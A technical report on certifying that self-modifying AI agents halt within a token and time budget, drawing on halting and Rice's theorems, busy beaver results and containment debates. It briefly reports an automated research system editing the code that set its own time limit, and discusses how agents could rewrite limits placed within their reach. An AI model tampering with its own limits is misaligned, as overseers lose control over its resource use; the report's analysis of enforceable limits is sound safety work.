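# Verifying that self-modifying AI agents halt within a resource budget

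## Agents that rewrite themselves, and what it means for one to stop within budget

A self-modifying AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks and can change the code, prompts, memory or model weights that determine its later behaviour. Each such change is called a self-modification. The agent between two self-modifications is called a version, and the version that replaces it is its successor. Many of these agents work on programming tasks, which suit them because rewriting an agent is itself a programming task.

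An agent halts, or terminates, if it stops after finitely many steps. A budget is a limit, set before the run, on steps, time, memory, money or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Verifying that an agent halts within its budget means producing a certificate, which is evidence for a stated claim. Someone else must be able to check this evidence without trusting whoever produced it. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts (the next section sets out this theorem), so a certificate has to concern one particular agent and one particular claim about it.

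### The loop and the program around it

Most current agents are built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces a continuation one token at a time. The model stops when its text is complete. An ordinary program around it, the harness, sends the prompt, reads the reply, runs any tool the reply specifies (a web search, a shell command, an edit to a file), adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. This is the agent loop. A planning loop is an agent loop that produces a plan. The harness prompts the model for a plan, checks it, and prompts again if the check fails, with no inherent limit on the number of attempts.

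Whether a loop ends depends on what controls whether it repeats. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a case from the open-source project bisheng. The harness keeps calling the model as long as the reply carries a status indicating a tool request. Each web search request adds two messages to the history, and the next call sends the longer history back, so every round uses more tokens than the last. The loop can exit, but only the model's output can trigger the exit, so Hou and colleagues do not count it as a bound.

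Software frameworks for building agents offer real bounds. LangChain has a maximum number of iterations, with a warning that switching it off may cause an infinite loop, and the OpenAI Agents SDK raises an error once a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. But developers leave these settings out or put them in the wrong place. Hou and colleagues wrote an analyser that reads an agent's source code without running it, and applied it to 6,549 Python agent projects. It flagged 74 loops, and manual review confirmed that 68 of them, in 47 projects, could go on calling models or tools with no effective limit. In 26 of the 68, the model's output controlled when the loop ended. The 47 projects are under one per cent of the total, but the true share is probably higher because the analyser detects only loops that are visible in the structure of the code. It misses agents that keep looping without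 making progress for reasons the code doesn't show.

### Four levels of halting

An end at one level gives no end at the next, so the question has to come up separately for each.

The lowest level is a single model call. Producing one token takes a fixed amount of computation, but the model stops on its own only when it produces a special end-of-text token, and nothing guarantees that it will. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note that implementations cut off the call after a fixed number of steps, so a single call always halts. They add that this guarantee no longer holds when the same model runs inside an outer agent loop.

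The second level is the outer loop, which covers a single task. A limit on the number of calls restores the guarantee at this level if it applies to the right loop. Hou and colleagues describe an agent inside a larger cycle, in which an evaluator rejects the agent's work and sends it back for another attempt. A limit on the inner agent's turns ends each attempt but doesn't limit the number of attempts.

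The level above the task is a version's working life, which lasts from when it starts running until a successor replaces it or the whole run ends. This includes every task the version works on and the writing of its successor. A version can finish all its tasks and then draft successors forever, rejecting each one as not good enough.

The top level is the chain of versions. If an agent only writes a copy of itself and hands over to the copy, every version can halt within a minute while the chain never ends. Melo and colleagues propose a global execution counter, a single count across the whole system that forces it into a final state. For a self-modifying agent, this counter has to carry over from each version to the next instead of restarting at zero.

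### Eventually, and within a budget

An agent that always halts can still break any budget. Suppose it reads a whole number from a web page and then makes that many model calls. Every run ends. Yet whatever limit its owner fixes beforehand, the page may hold a larger number. The two claims differ in the order of their parts:

- Halts eventually: for every run there is some number of steps n by which that run has ended.
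- Halts within budget: there is one number B, fixed before any run, by which every run has ended.

In the first claim, n may differ from run to run, and nobody needs to know it in advance. Only the second claim is useful to someone who pays for the runs. Neither implies that the agent finishes its work. If the harness kills a run halfway through a file edit, the run has halted within budget but left the edit incomplete.

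There are also different ways to support a claim of this kind, such as the claim that no task uses more than 30 model calls. If a tester runs a thousand tasks and never sees more than 22 calls, that is good evidence about those thousand tasks and weaker evidence about the next. Someone who reads the code and finds a counter that starts at 30, falls by one with each call and ends the loop at zero has proved the claim for every possible task, provided that the code they read is the code that runs. A cut-off counts the calls and kills the run at the limit, which makes the claim true without predicting how many calls a task would use.

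Self-modification can undermine all three. The thousand tests were run on an older version of the agent. The proviso in the proof fails as soon as the agent edits the loop. A cut-off works only if the agent cannot tamper with it, and in 2024 The AI Scientist, an automated research system, edited the code that set its time limit. Here, a "meter" means a counter that stops the run at the limit and is outside everything the agent can change.

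### Systems that edit their own code

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has found a proof that the rewrite raises its expected utility, the score it is designed to maximise. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the design was not feasible to implement until capable language-model agents arrived. The proof covers halting only to the extent that the utility function rewards it.

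Gödel Agent (2024) kept the self-reference but dropped the proof. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it works by monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program while it runs, and aims to search the whole space of possible agent designs. It can also modify the procedure by which it modifies itself. Live-SWE-Agent (2025), which the survey also covers, changes during the run too, mainly by building itself new tools in the middle of a software task. Such agents make the levels set out above harder to separate, because several versions of an agent may work on one task, with no obvious pause between versions in which to check the new one.

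The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does have such a pause. It starts from one simple coding agent with two tools, a shell and a file editor. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate model reads the logs of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement, which the parent writes into its own Python code. The program tests the resulting child on 10 coding tasks and, if it does well enough, on 50 more. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

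An agent in this system may change its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the weights of the underlying model, how the archive is maintained or the rule for choosing parents. The outer loop stops after 80 iterations, and every execution inside the sandbox (an isolated environment that keeps the agent away from the host machine) has a strict time limit. Even with these limits, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

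Only 51.3% of the rewritten agents on SWE-bench kept the basic ability to edit code, and the program discarded the rest. With either self-improvement or the archive switched off, the figure fell to 32.5%. These percentages don't measure how often agents failed to halt, because the discarded agents include those that crashed or edited code badly as well as any that hung. Hanging was clearly a concern, since the prompt for the model that proposes improvements forbids endless `while True` loops because they can cause the agent "to get stuck and not respond". The model may not follow that instruction, so the time limit is needed to stop any agent that still loops endlessly.

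*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor from partly the same team, makes more of the system editable. It combines the agent that solves tasks and the agent that writes modifications into a single program. The agent can edit all of this program, including memory, error handling, control flow and the number of model calls and retries. An evolved agent can therefore rewrite its own agent loop and any limit written inside it. The agent cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model or the number of rounds, and each round has a timeout. The rule for choosing parents is also fixed in the main experiments, but a side experiment let the agent edit it.

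The initial agent in this system is told how many rounds remain, and it can plan around that number but cannot raise it. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the number of rounds is also a weak measure of resource use, because an evolved agent can make more or fewer model calls within a round, limited only by the timeout. They estimate that a 100-round run on two of their domains, paper review and robotics, uses 33 million tokens for self-modification and 50.6 million for evaluation, or 83.6 million in total. These figures estimate typical use, whereas a ceiling would require a worst-case limit on the tokens used in each round. Deriving that limit from a timeout in seconds requires knowing the maximum number of tokens the agent can process per second, including in parallel calls.

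In both systems, then, a counting loop and a clock that the agent cannot edit guarantee halting. The benchmark scores are used to choose which versions to keep and don't guarantee halting, since the clock must stop a hung version before it can be scored.

### The example agent

The rest of this report uses one invented coding agent as its example. It is modeled on the Darwin Gödel Machine but, for simplicity, keeps no archive. Each successor replaces the version that wrote it, so the versions form a single sequence.

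| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| One model call | at most 20,000 tokens and 120 seconds |
| One task | at most 30 model calls |
| Trial of each version | 10 tasks |
| Writing a successor | at most 30 model calls |
| Chain of versions | up to 12 successors |
| Budget for the whole run | 100 million tokens and 72 hours |

The first five rows cover the four levels, from the single call up to the chain. The last row is the claim to certify, that the run halts before using more than 100 million tokens or 72 hours, whatever the tasks contain or the agent writes into its successors.

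Before anyone multiplies the rows together and compares the result with the budget, somebody has to establish whether each limit follows by proof from the code, is enforced by a mechanism outside the agent, or has only been assumed by the designers. The result is only as reliable as the limits that go into it, and the table does not enforce them. If the limit of 30 calls is in a file that the agent may rewrite, the fourth version can delete it for the fifth, and the result no longer applies. The table also leaves out tools. A test suite that the agent starts can run all night without using a single token. Can anyone establish the basis for each of this agent's limits before the run begins, well enough that a sceptical stranger could check the result?

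## Which questions about halting can be answered

Some questions about halting can be answered by a method that is always right, but no such method can exist for others. A small change of wording can change whether a question has such a method, so justifying the limits on the example agent requires knowing which claims about them a method can check.

### Why no program decides halting

Alan Turing published the basic result in 1937. A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another as its input, or even take itself. Suppose someone has written a program H that takes any program p and any input x, always stops, and outputs "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if p runs for ever. From H, anyone can build a program D:

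1. D takes a program p as its input.
2. D uses H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
3. If H outputs "yes", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "no", D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no", so H is wrong in both cases. The argument does not depend on how H works, so every candidate for H fails on some program.

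If p halts on x, running it long enough will confirm this. But no method can confirm every case in which a program runs forever. If one existed, we could run it alongside p until one of the two finished, and so decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

Halting is still undecidable for programs that take no input. Gajser (2013) gives a short argument in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*. For any program p and input x, one can write a new program that takes no input, writes down x and then runs p on it. A method that decided halting for programs without input would therefore decide it for p on x. This kind of argument, called a reduction, turns each case of a problem known to be undecidable into a case of another problem, which must then be undecidable too.

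Verifying that a program halts on every input is harder still, and this is the claim an agent's owner usually wants, since nobody lists the agent's tasks in advance. Gajser's reduction takes any program p without input and builds a program q that uses only the length of its own input, as a time limit. On an input of n symbols, q runs p for n + 1 steps, then enters an endless loop if p has halted and stops otherwise. So q halts on every input exactly when p never halts. A method that could confirm every true claim that a program halts on every input could therefore confirm every case of a program running forever, which is impossible. No method can refute every false claim either, because a program that ignores its input and runs p halts on every input exactly when p halts.

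### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to almost every other property of what a program computes. Each program computes a partial function, which gives an output for each input on which the program halts and is undefined for the rest. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) defines a property of programs as extensional if any two programs that compute the same partial function either both have it or both lack it. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice proved that every non-trivial extensional property of programs is undecidable.

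The proof is a reduction from halting. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) gives a version for a small language of while-loops, and the steps are the same for any general-purpose language:

1. Take a non-trivial extensional property P, and consider a program that loops for ever on every input. Suppose that it lacks P. (If it has P, use the property of lacking P instead, since a method for either one decides both.)
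2. Some program g has P, because P is non-trivial.
3. Given any program p and input x, write a program q that takes an input y, runs p on x, throws the result away, and then runs g on y.
4. If p halts on x, q computes the same function as g, so q has P. If p runs for ever on x, q never gets as far as g. It then computes the same function as the endless loop, so it lacks P.
5. A method for deciding P, applied to the text of q, would therefore decide whether p halts on x.

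Step 4 works only because P is extensional, so the theorem covers only extensional properties. Two sorting programs can compute the same function although one takes a second and the other a century, so "finishes within a million steps" is not an extensional property. Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, stress this limit with the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, which anyone can decide by running it for seven steps. The theorem also doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, an example from Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026).

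Whether "halts on every input" is extensional depends on the version of the theorem. It is extensional in the version for partial functions, because a function is undefined exactly where its program runs forever. Hemaspaandra and Rothe use a version that concerns only the set of inputs a program accepts. That set does not distinguish rejecting an input from running forever on it, so their version does not cover halting, which needs a separate proof such as Gajser's.

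A property can also be undecidable without being extensional. Rice's theorem as stated above does not apply to the property "leaves this part of the memory untouched", because two programs with the same outputs may use memory differently, although *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* lists it among the examples for the theorem. The property is still undecidable in general, by nearly the same construction, in which q runs p on x elsewhere in memory and then writes to the protected part. So for the example agent, no general method can decide from a version's code whether it will ever overwrite the file that holds its limit of 30 calls. A file permission that blocks the write removes the need to decide this.

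These theorems do not make any single question about a single program undecidable, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions. For one fixed program and one fixed question, either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" gives the right answer, and the difficulty is knowing which. Undecidability concerns methods that must work for infinitely many programs, whereas a certificate concerns a single program.

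### Claims and their status

The table below lists the most common claims about an agent. A "step" is one basic operation of the machine, and k is a number fixed in advance.

| Claim about a program | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It halts on this input | Undecidable | Running it confirms a "yes"; no method confirms every "no" |
| It halts on every input | Undecidable | No method confirms every "yes" or every "no" |
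| It halts within k steps on this input | Decidable | Run it for k steps |
| It halts within k steps on every input | Decidable | In k steps it can read at most k symbols |
| It takes at most f(n) steps on every input of length n | Undecidable in general | Gajser's reduction, for bounds that leave time to read the whole input |
| It halts on this input, on a machine with fixed memory | Decidable | The machine has finitely many configurations, so a long enough run must repeat one |

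The question in the fourth row can be answered even though there are infinitely many inputs. The first k steps depend on at most the first k symbols of the input, so a tester needs to try only inputs of up to k symbols. With an alphabet of 0 and 1, there are 2^(k+1) − 1 of these, which is 63 for k = 5 and more than two billion for k = 30.

An owner may prefer a bound that grows with the task, such as a hundred steps for every symbol of input. Gajser studied such bounds on Turing machines, a standard simplified model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite set of states and a table of rules, and at each step it reads a symbol on a tape, writes one, moves to a neighbouring cell and changes state. For machines with several tapes, no method can always tell whether a machine stops within f(n) steps on every input of length n, if f(n) is at least n + 1 for every n. The proof uses the clock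 program q, which takes exactly n + 1 steps on an input of length n if p never halts, and runs forever on some inputs if p halts. If f(n) is less than n + 1 for some length n, a machine within the bound never reads past the first n symbols of any input. Its running time then has a constant limit, so a finite number of tests is enough to check the bound.

Single-tape machines have a higher threshold. They cannot keep a clock on one tape while working on another, so they must carry the count back and forth across the input, which takes on the order of n log n steps. Gajser shows that bounds of at least n + 1 that grow at least as fast as n log n are undecidable for these machines, while well-behaved bounds that grow more slowly, such as Cn + D for fixed whole numbers C and D, are decidable. The proof of decidability uses crossing sequences. A crossing sequence lists the states in which the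 machine passes over a given boundary between two cells, and so records all the information carried across it. Below the threshold, these lists cannot exceed a fixed length, so only finitely many are possible, and a finite set of short inputs is enough to check the bound. Ordinary computers can count while they work, so the result for several tapes is the relevant one for agents.

Gajser also proves that no method can decide whether a program has any constant bound on its running time. Given a program p, let r be a program that, on an input of n symbols, runs p for up to n steps, stops if p stops, and otherwise takes one more step and stops. This program halts on every input. If p halts after, say, 500 steps, r never needs much more than 500, but if p never halts, r takes longer and longer as its inputs grow. Deciding whether r has a constant bound would therefore decide whether p halts,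 so the problem is undecidable in general even for programs known to halt on every input. Whether a specific number B bounds every run is decidable (fourth row of the table).

The last row depends on memory. If everything that can affect a machine's next step fits into m bits, the machine has at most 2^m different configurations. A run of more than 2^m steps must return to an earlier configuration, and from there a deterministic machine repeats forever. Whether the machine halts can therefore be decided in principle, but a single kilobyte already allows about 10^2,466 configurations. The argument also requires that the machine receive no outside input. An agent that reads web pages or calls a model on someone else's server meets this condition only if the m bits include those machines too.

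### What a bounded check costs

One can check whether a program halts within k steps by running it for k steps. A time-limited version of Turing's argument proves that no method that works for every program can be much faster.

Suppose a program C always decides correctly, for any p, x and k, whether program p halts on input x within k steps. We can then build a program D that takes p and k and uses C to check whether p halts within k steps when its input is p and k. If C outputs "yes", D loops forever, and if C outputs "no", D stops at once. When D is given its own text and some k, a "yes" from C would be wrong, because D would then loop forever. C must therefore output "no", and D stops. For that "no" to be correct, D must have taken more than k steps. Apart from some copying of its input, D spent all of those steps running C, so C needed almost k steps to answer.

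The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, generalises this argument to show that machines with sufficiently more time can solve problems that they cannot solve with less. Checking a step limit looks slower when its running time is measured against the length of the question, because a 30-digit limit allows at least 10^29 steps. By this measure, bounded halting is complete for exponential time, which means that a program can solve it in exponential time and that every other problem solvable in exponential time translates quickly into it. A check of step limits that was fast in every case would therefore make all of those problems fast to solve, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

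Verifying the budget for every input adds another difficulty. Finding an input of at most k symbols on which a program runs for more than k steps is NP-complete. As with other NP-complete problems, a solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. A method whose running time grew only as a power of k would lead to fast methods for all of these problems.

These are worst cases, though, and the program D that makes the check slow is built from the method it defeats. Many programs are much quicker to read than to run. A reader can see in a moment that a two-line loop halts after adding one to a counter a trillion times, without running all trillion rounds. The same is true of the example agent. Running one task up to its limit of 30 model calls can use 600,000 tokens, and the result covers only that task with one set of replies. If the model has a vocabulary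 of 100,000 tokens, a reply of 1,000 tokens can take 10^5,000 forms, which is far too many to test. Inspecting a counter that the agent cannot edit takes a few minutes.

### Self-modification as an ordinary program

Self-modification adds no new kind of undecidability, although a proof about an agent's code no longer applies once the agent changes that code. The agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine are written in Python, and a Python interpreter holds the code it runs in memory, as data. That code can write new code for the interpreter to run, while the interpreter's own program stays the same. A run of the agent with all its successors is therefore a run of one fixed program, whose input consists of the first version's code and the tasks. If the agent also starts programs in other languages, the processor takes the interpreter's place in this argument, because its fixed circuit carries out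 whatever instructions the memory contains.

Every row of the table applies to this fixed program. Running it for k steps shows whether the whole chain of versions halts within k steps, however often the agent rewrites itself. In a machine with fixed memory, new code takes up part of that memory, so the count of configurations still holds. The questions listed as undecidable are already undecidable for programs that never change.

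Gumbau Mezquita reaches the same conclusion formally. He numbers all programs and treats self-modification as a computable function from the number of one version to the number of the next. He then uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next change. He regards this as another instance of the same obstruction. For example, suppose a version only writes out the program q from the proof of Rice's theorem, with a g that always halts, and then hands over to q. That version halts within milliseconds, but whether q halts on every task depends on whether p halts on x, which no general method can decide.

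With a self-modifying agent, an analyst does lose the fixed list of loops that an ordinary program provides. An ordinary program has finitely many loops, all in its text, so an analyst can look for a limit on each. The analyser that Hou and colleagues built for agent projects works from such a list. In a self-modifying agent, the only loop certain to stay the same is the interpreter's, which fetches an instruction, carries it out and repeats until it executes an instruction to stop. An analyst learns nothing about the agent by studying that loop. The loops of the agent's seventh version, for example, are in data that does not exist when the run begins. A proof completed by then must either cover any loop the agent might write or rely on something the agent cannot change.

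### How small an unsolved program can be

The busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, measures how small a program can be before nobody can tell whether it halts. Among Turing machines with n states and the symbols 0 and 1 that halt when started on a tape of zeros, the longest run takes S(n) steps. Anyone who knows S(n) can decide whether any n-state machine of this kind halts on that tape, because a machine still running after S(n) steps will never stop. No algorithm can therefore compute S(n) for all n, but people can still try to prove its value for particular n.

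*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that runs for this many steps in 1989, but nobody had proved that every other five-state machine either halts no later or never halts. In 1990 Allen Brady predicted that nobody ever would. Five states allow about 16.7 trillion rule tables, but leaving out duplicates and rules that a machine never reaches cuts the number to 181,385,789. Blanchard and colleagues ran these machines through a series of deciders, algorithms that each settle a large family of machines and output "unknown" for the others.

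Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, enters an endless repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, far too many to test one by one. The whole argument is written in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and is a certificate in the sense this report uses. The main development has 27,274 lines, but a sceptic who trusts Coq needs to read only the 121-line file that contains the theorem and its definitions.

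At six states the method runs into open mathematics. Blanchard and colleagues describe a machine called Antihydra, which halts exactly when the following program does:

```
x, a = 8, 0
while a >= 0:
    a = a + 2 if x % 2 == 0 else a - 1
    x = x + x // 2
```

The program increases x by about half in each round, giving the values 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It adds two to a counter, a, if x was even, subtracts one if x was odd, and stops if a falls below zero. If even and odd values came up like tosses of a fair coin, a would tend to rise, and its chance of ever falling below zero from the value reached in simulations, more than a billion, would be about 4.84 × 10^−224,394,395. The program therefore almost certainly runs for ever, but nobody has proved it. Its rule resembles the one in the Collatz problem, which halves even numbers and triples odd ones before adding one, and that problem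 has remained unsolved for decades.

Antihydra is one of 608 six-state machines that remained undecided on 30 October 2026, or 1,303 if equivalent machines are counted separately, according to *BB(6)*, a page kept by bbchallenge, the online community behind the five-state proof. The community has run all of them for 10^13 steps. Understanding how a machine works doesn't necessarily show whether it halts. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, used an AI system to find exact arithmetic rules for eleven of the undecided machines and to prove the rules correct in Lean, another proof checker. The rules completely describe each machine's run from a blank tape, but it is still unknown whether any of the eleven halts.

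Other six-state machines do halt, but only after more steps than any budget could cover. Blanchard and colleagues give a lower bound on the number of steps in the longest known run. It is a tower of twos, each the exponent of the one below, and the tower's height is the value of another tower of 65,536 twos. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that nobody could physically write out such numbers in standard notation.

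With more states, whether a machine halts can depend on a hard mathematical question. A machine with 25 states halts exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, the 1742 claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, is false. A machine with 748 states searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, that machine never halts, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that this cannot be proved in ZF. So a given set of axioms can be insufficient to determine whether even one particular program halts.

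The example agent could write Antihydra's four lines into a successor. A checker that always stops and never certifies a false claim must therefore sometimes output "unknown", as the busy beaver deciders do. How often this happens depends on the programs. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,328 C programs from an annual competition for verification tools. The task is to determine whether a program halts on every input. A correct "terminates" earns two points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong "terminates" loses 32. The best tools settle many of these programs. Two language models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored higher than all but one of the competition's tools when the researchers counted a verdict only if ten samples agreed.

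A model can give the correct verdict without giving a proof that can be checked. For programs that can run for ever, the competition also requires a description of an endless run that another tool can check. When GPT-5 correctly identified such a program, its description passed the check in only 41.4% of cases. The researchers did not ask the models to prove the verdict "terminates", which is the one needed to verify a resource budget.

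## Whether the theorems make self-improving agents impossible to certify

Several authors have applied these theorems directly to AI, and some conclude that nobody can contain a sufficiently capable system or certify one that keeps rewriting itself. Most of the proofs are correct. The disagreement is about their assumptions, so how far they affect a claim about halting depends on the individual steps of each proof.

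### Containment as a halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, consider a program R that acts on the world and takes the state of the world, D, as its input. Containing R requires two functions. Harm(R, D) determines whether running R on D would harm people. Control(R, D) blocks the run if it would and allows it otherwise. The proof that no algorithm computes Harm is a reduction from halting:

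1. Assume that the programming language has an operation, HarmHumans(), that harms people and takes a finite time.
2. Write a program HaltHarm that takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then carries out HarmHumans().
3. Running T in isolation harms nobody, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I.
4. An algorithm for Harm, applied to HaltHarm, would therefore decide whether any T halts on any I, which is impossible.

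This shows that no algorithm gives the right answer for every pair of R and D. To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, which runs any program it receives as input, and that D can contain any such program. The problem is then undecidable even for one fixed R.

Their definition of containment also requires Control to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. The theorem rules out a control that never errs in either direction, but not one that errs only by blocking harmless runs. For example, a control that blocks everything prevents all harm. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the best anyone can achieve is a small but positive error rate. That is true of a method that must answer "harmful" or "harmless" for every program, but a checker that may output "unknown", as the busy beaver deciders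 do, can avoid wrong answers altogether.

### The standard reply, and agents that run any code

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the usual reply that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but engineers need to reason about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

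Designers can also choose a class of programs that makes proofs easy. A commenter in the forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source* gives the languages Coq and Idris as examples, because a program that passes their type checks is certain to halt. (In Idris this holds only for code that also passes a separate check for totality.)

Any such class leaves out some programs that do halt. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that for every sound checker of n bits there is a compliant program, about n bits long, that the checker fails to certify. A version for halting is easy to construct. The program takes a number k and runs the checker on itself with each of the first k possible certificates. If the checker accepts one, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. A sound checker can never accept a certificate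 for this program, so the program always stops but is never certified. A designer can accept this loss if nobody needs the programs left out.

The reply is weaker for an agent that runs code it has just written. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes a very simple agent called a relay. Given an input x, the relay has a computer run a program p on x. If that run ends, it has the computer run a second program, q, and then stops. Anyone can read and understand this agent completely. But if p is an interpreter that can run any program, no algorithm can determine for every x whether the agent will reach q. For the same reason, none can determine for every x whether it halts.

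CSER answers that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. This is hard to apply to a coding agent, whose job is to write and run programs. But a time limit on each request is enough to make the relay halt. The relay makes at most two requests, so it stops within roughly twice the limit, and nobody has to analyse p.

### Systems built to halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) accepts that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary systems. It proposes starting from components with a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For instance, one layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, and so does any fixed number of layers. An open-ended loop breaks the guarantee, so the paper adds the global execution counter.

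Their alignment method also depends on halting. They assume there is a judge, a function that approves or rejects each output. Testing a network on every input of L bits would take 2^L runs, so they run the judge on each output as it appears and replace rejected outputs with a harmless default. If the model doesn't halt, the judge may never receive an output.

They also claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable, which is too strong. Suppose Gajser's clock program gives a bad output instead of looping when it finds that p has halted. It then halts on every input, but all its outputs are good only if p never halts. In the case Melo and colleagues work out in detail, the check is finite because the inputs have a fixed length. A step limit has the same effect, because it also limits how much input the program can read. A budget can therefore make a property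 decidable where a guarantee of eventual halting would not.

The limit must also be low enough to be useful. Melo and colleagues suggest a tractable limit of around 2^80 steps, but a machine doing a billion steps per second would need about 38 million years to reach it. At that speed, the example agent could run about 2^48 steps in its 72 hours.

As an alternative, Melo and colleagues propose a utility function that penalises time. They described it in words in their 2024 preprint and wrote it as U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t) in the journal version. R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that keeps rising and eventually exceeds any possible reward. They say this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the agent maximises U, can recognise that stopping is better, and never rewrites U, whereas a counter that ends the run requires none of these conditions.

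### Whether a property survives the next rewrite

Gumbau Mezquita objects that this remedy covers only one fixed structure, such as a single machine of known size. He grants that exhaustive search can decide a property there, although the search may take too long to carry out. But he uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 to show that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds on every finite machine. His objection matters for certificates obtained by exhaustive search, since they cover only the machine searched. But a proof that a counter falls by one at every step holds for machines of any size.

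His theorem on self-modification, mentioned in the previous section, concerns a property P of what programs compute and a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor both have P or both lack it. The theorem assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on what the current version computes. Real agents often break this assumption because they read their own source code, and two versions of the code that compute the same function may lead to different edits. The theorem also assumes that at least one program with P has a successor without it.

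From this he infers that even when a version is known to have P, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will. That doesn't follow. In his own example, P is the property of halting on every input, and the rule turns each program into one that runs forever on every input except zero. If a version has P, its successor always lacks it, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct. But the conclusion holds for an agent that may write any successor. The version in the previous section that writes out the program q shows why, since it certainly halts but its successor may not.

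He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, and therefore only for narrow AI. Another of his theorems shows that a checker that observes each version on finitely many inputs, and passes it if everything observed is correct, can pass an endless series of versions that all misbehave on other inputs. The example agent's trial has this weakness, because a successor could complete all 10 tasks and loop forever on the eleventh. He also argues that any checker that finishes in finite time can inspect only a limited part of a program's behaviour, but this overlooks checkers that read code. For example, someone who reads a program consisting only of `return 0` knows what it does on infinitely many inputs.

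### A fixed interpreter with a step counter

For halting, there is a property that survives every rewrite. Suppose that the agent and all its successors run inside this program:

```
def run(code, task, k):
    state = load(code, task)
    while k > 0 and not finished(state):
        state = step(state)
        k = k - 1
    return state
```

The variable `state` holds everything the agent can change, including its own code, and `step` carries out one basic instruction. The number `k` and the text of `run` are outside `state`, so when the agent rewrites itself, the count continues from where it was. Since `k` is a whole number that falls by one each round, the loop ends after at most `k` rounds. The proof uses no facts about the agent's code, so it also covers code the agent has not yet written.

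`run` produces a different program, which gives the same result as the original code on tasks that finish within `k` steps and cuts off the rest. This doesn't contradict Turing or Rice, because `run` doesn't predict whether the original code would halt by itself. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't apply, because every version inside `run` halts on every task and no rewrite can destroy that property. The versions may still compute different functions, so this is an exception to his claim that only systems that have stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

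The argument relies on several conditions:

- Each step must take a limited time. Python's `exec` command can run a whole program, so counting it as one step would let an endless loop hide inside that step.
- All the agent's work must go through `step`. Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together, and the same is true of halting. Two agents that each answer a message and stop can keep each other busy forever unless they share one count.
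- The agent must have no way to change `k`. Melo and colleagues also suggest building the limit into the model's own hidden parameters, but an agent that can edit its weights could remove a limit placed there.

Because the example agent's tools can run without using tokens, it also needs its 72-hour limit, enforced by a clock outside the agent.

### What the step counter leaves open

The proof works for any `k`, including zero, so it doesn't show that the agent completes any useful work. The counter doesn't prevent harm either. If T halts after ten steps, HaltHarm starts doing harm immediately afterwards, long before any realistic limit. Pérez-Acle proves that, in the worst case, checking for a forbidden action within a budget takes as long as checking a step limit, which is about as long as running the program to the limit. A check that is always faster must sometimes abstain or make a mistake.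 Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the hard cases are not typical and come from programs built to defeat the checker. This is only weak evidence about self-improving agents, since they don't write programs at random.

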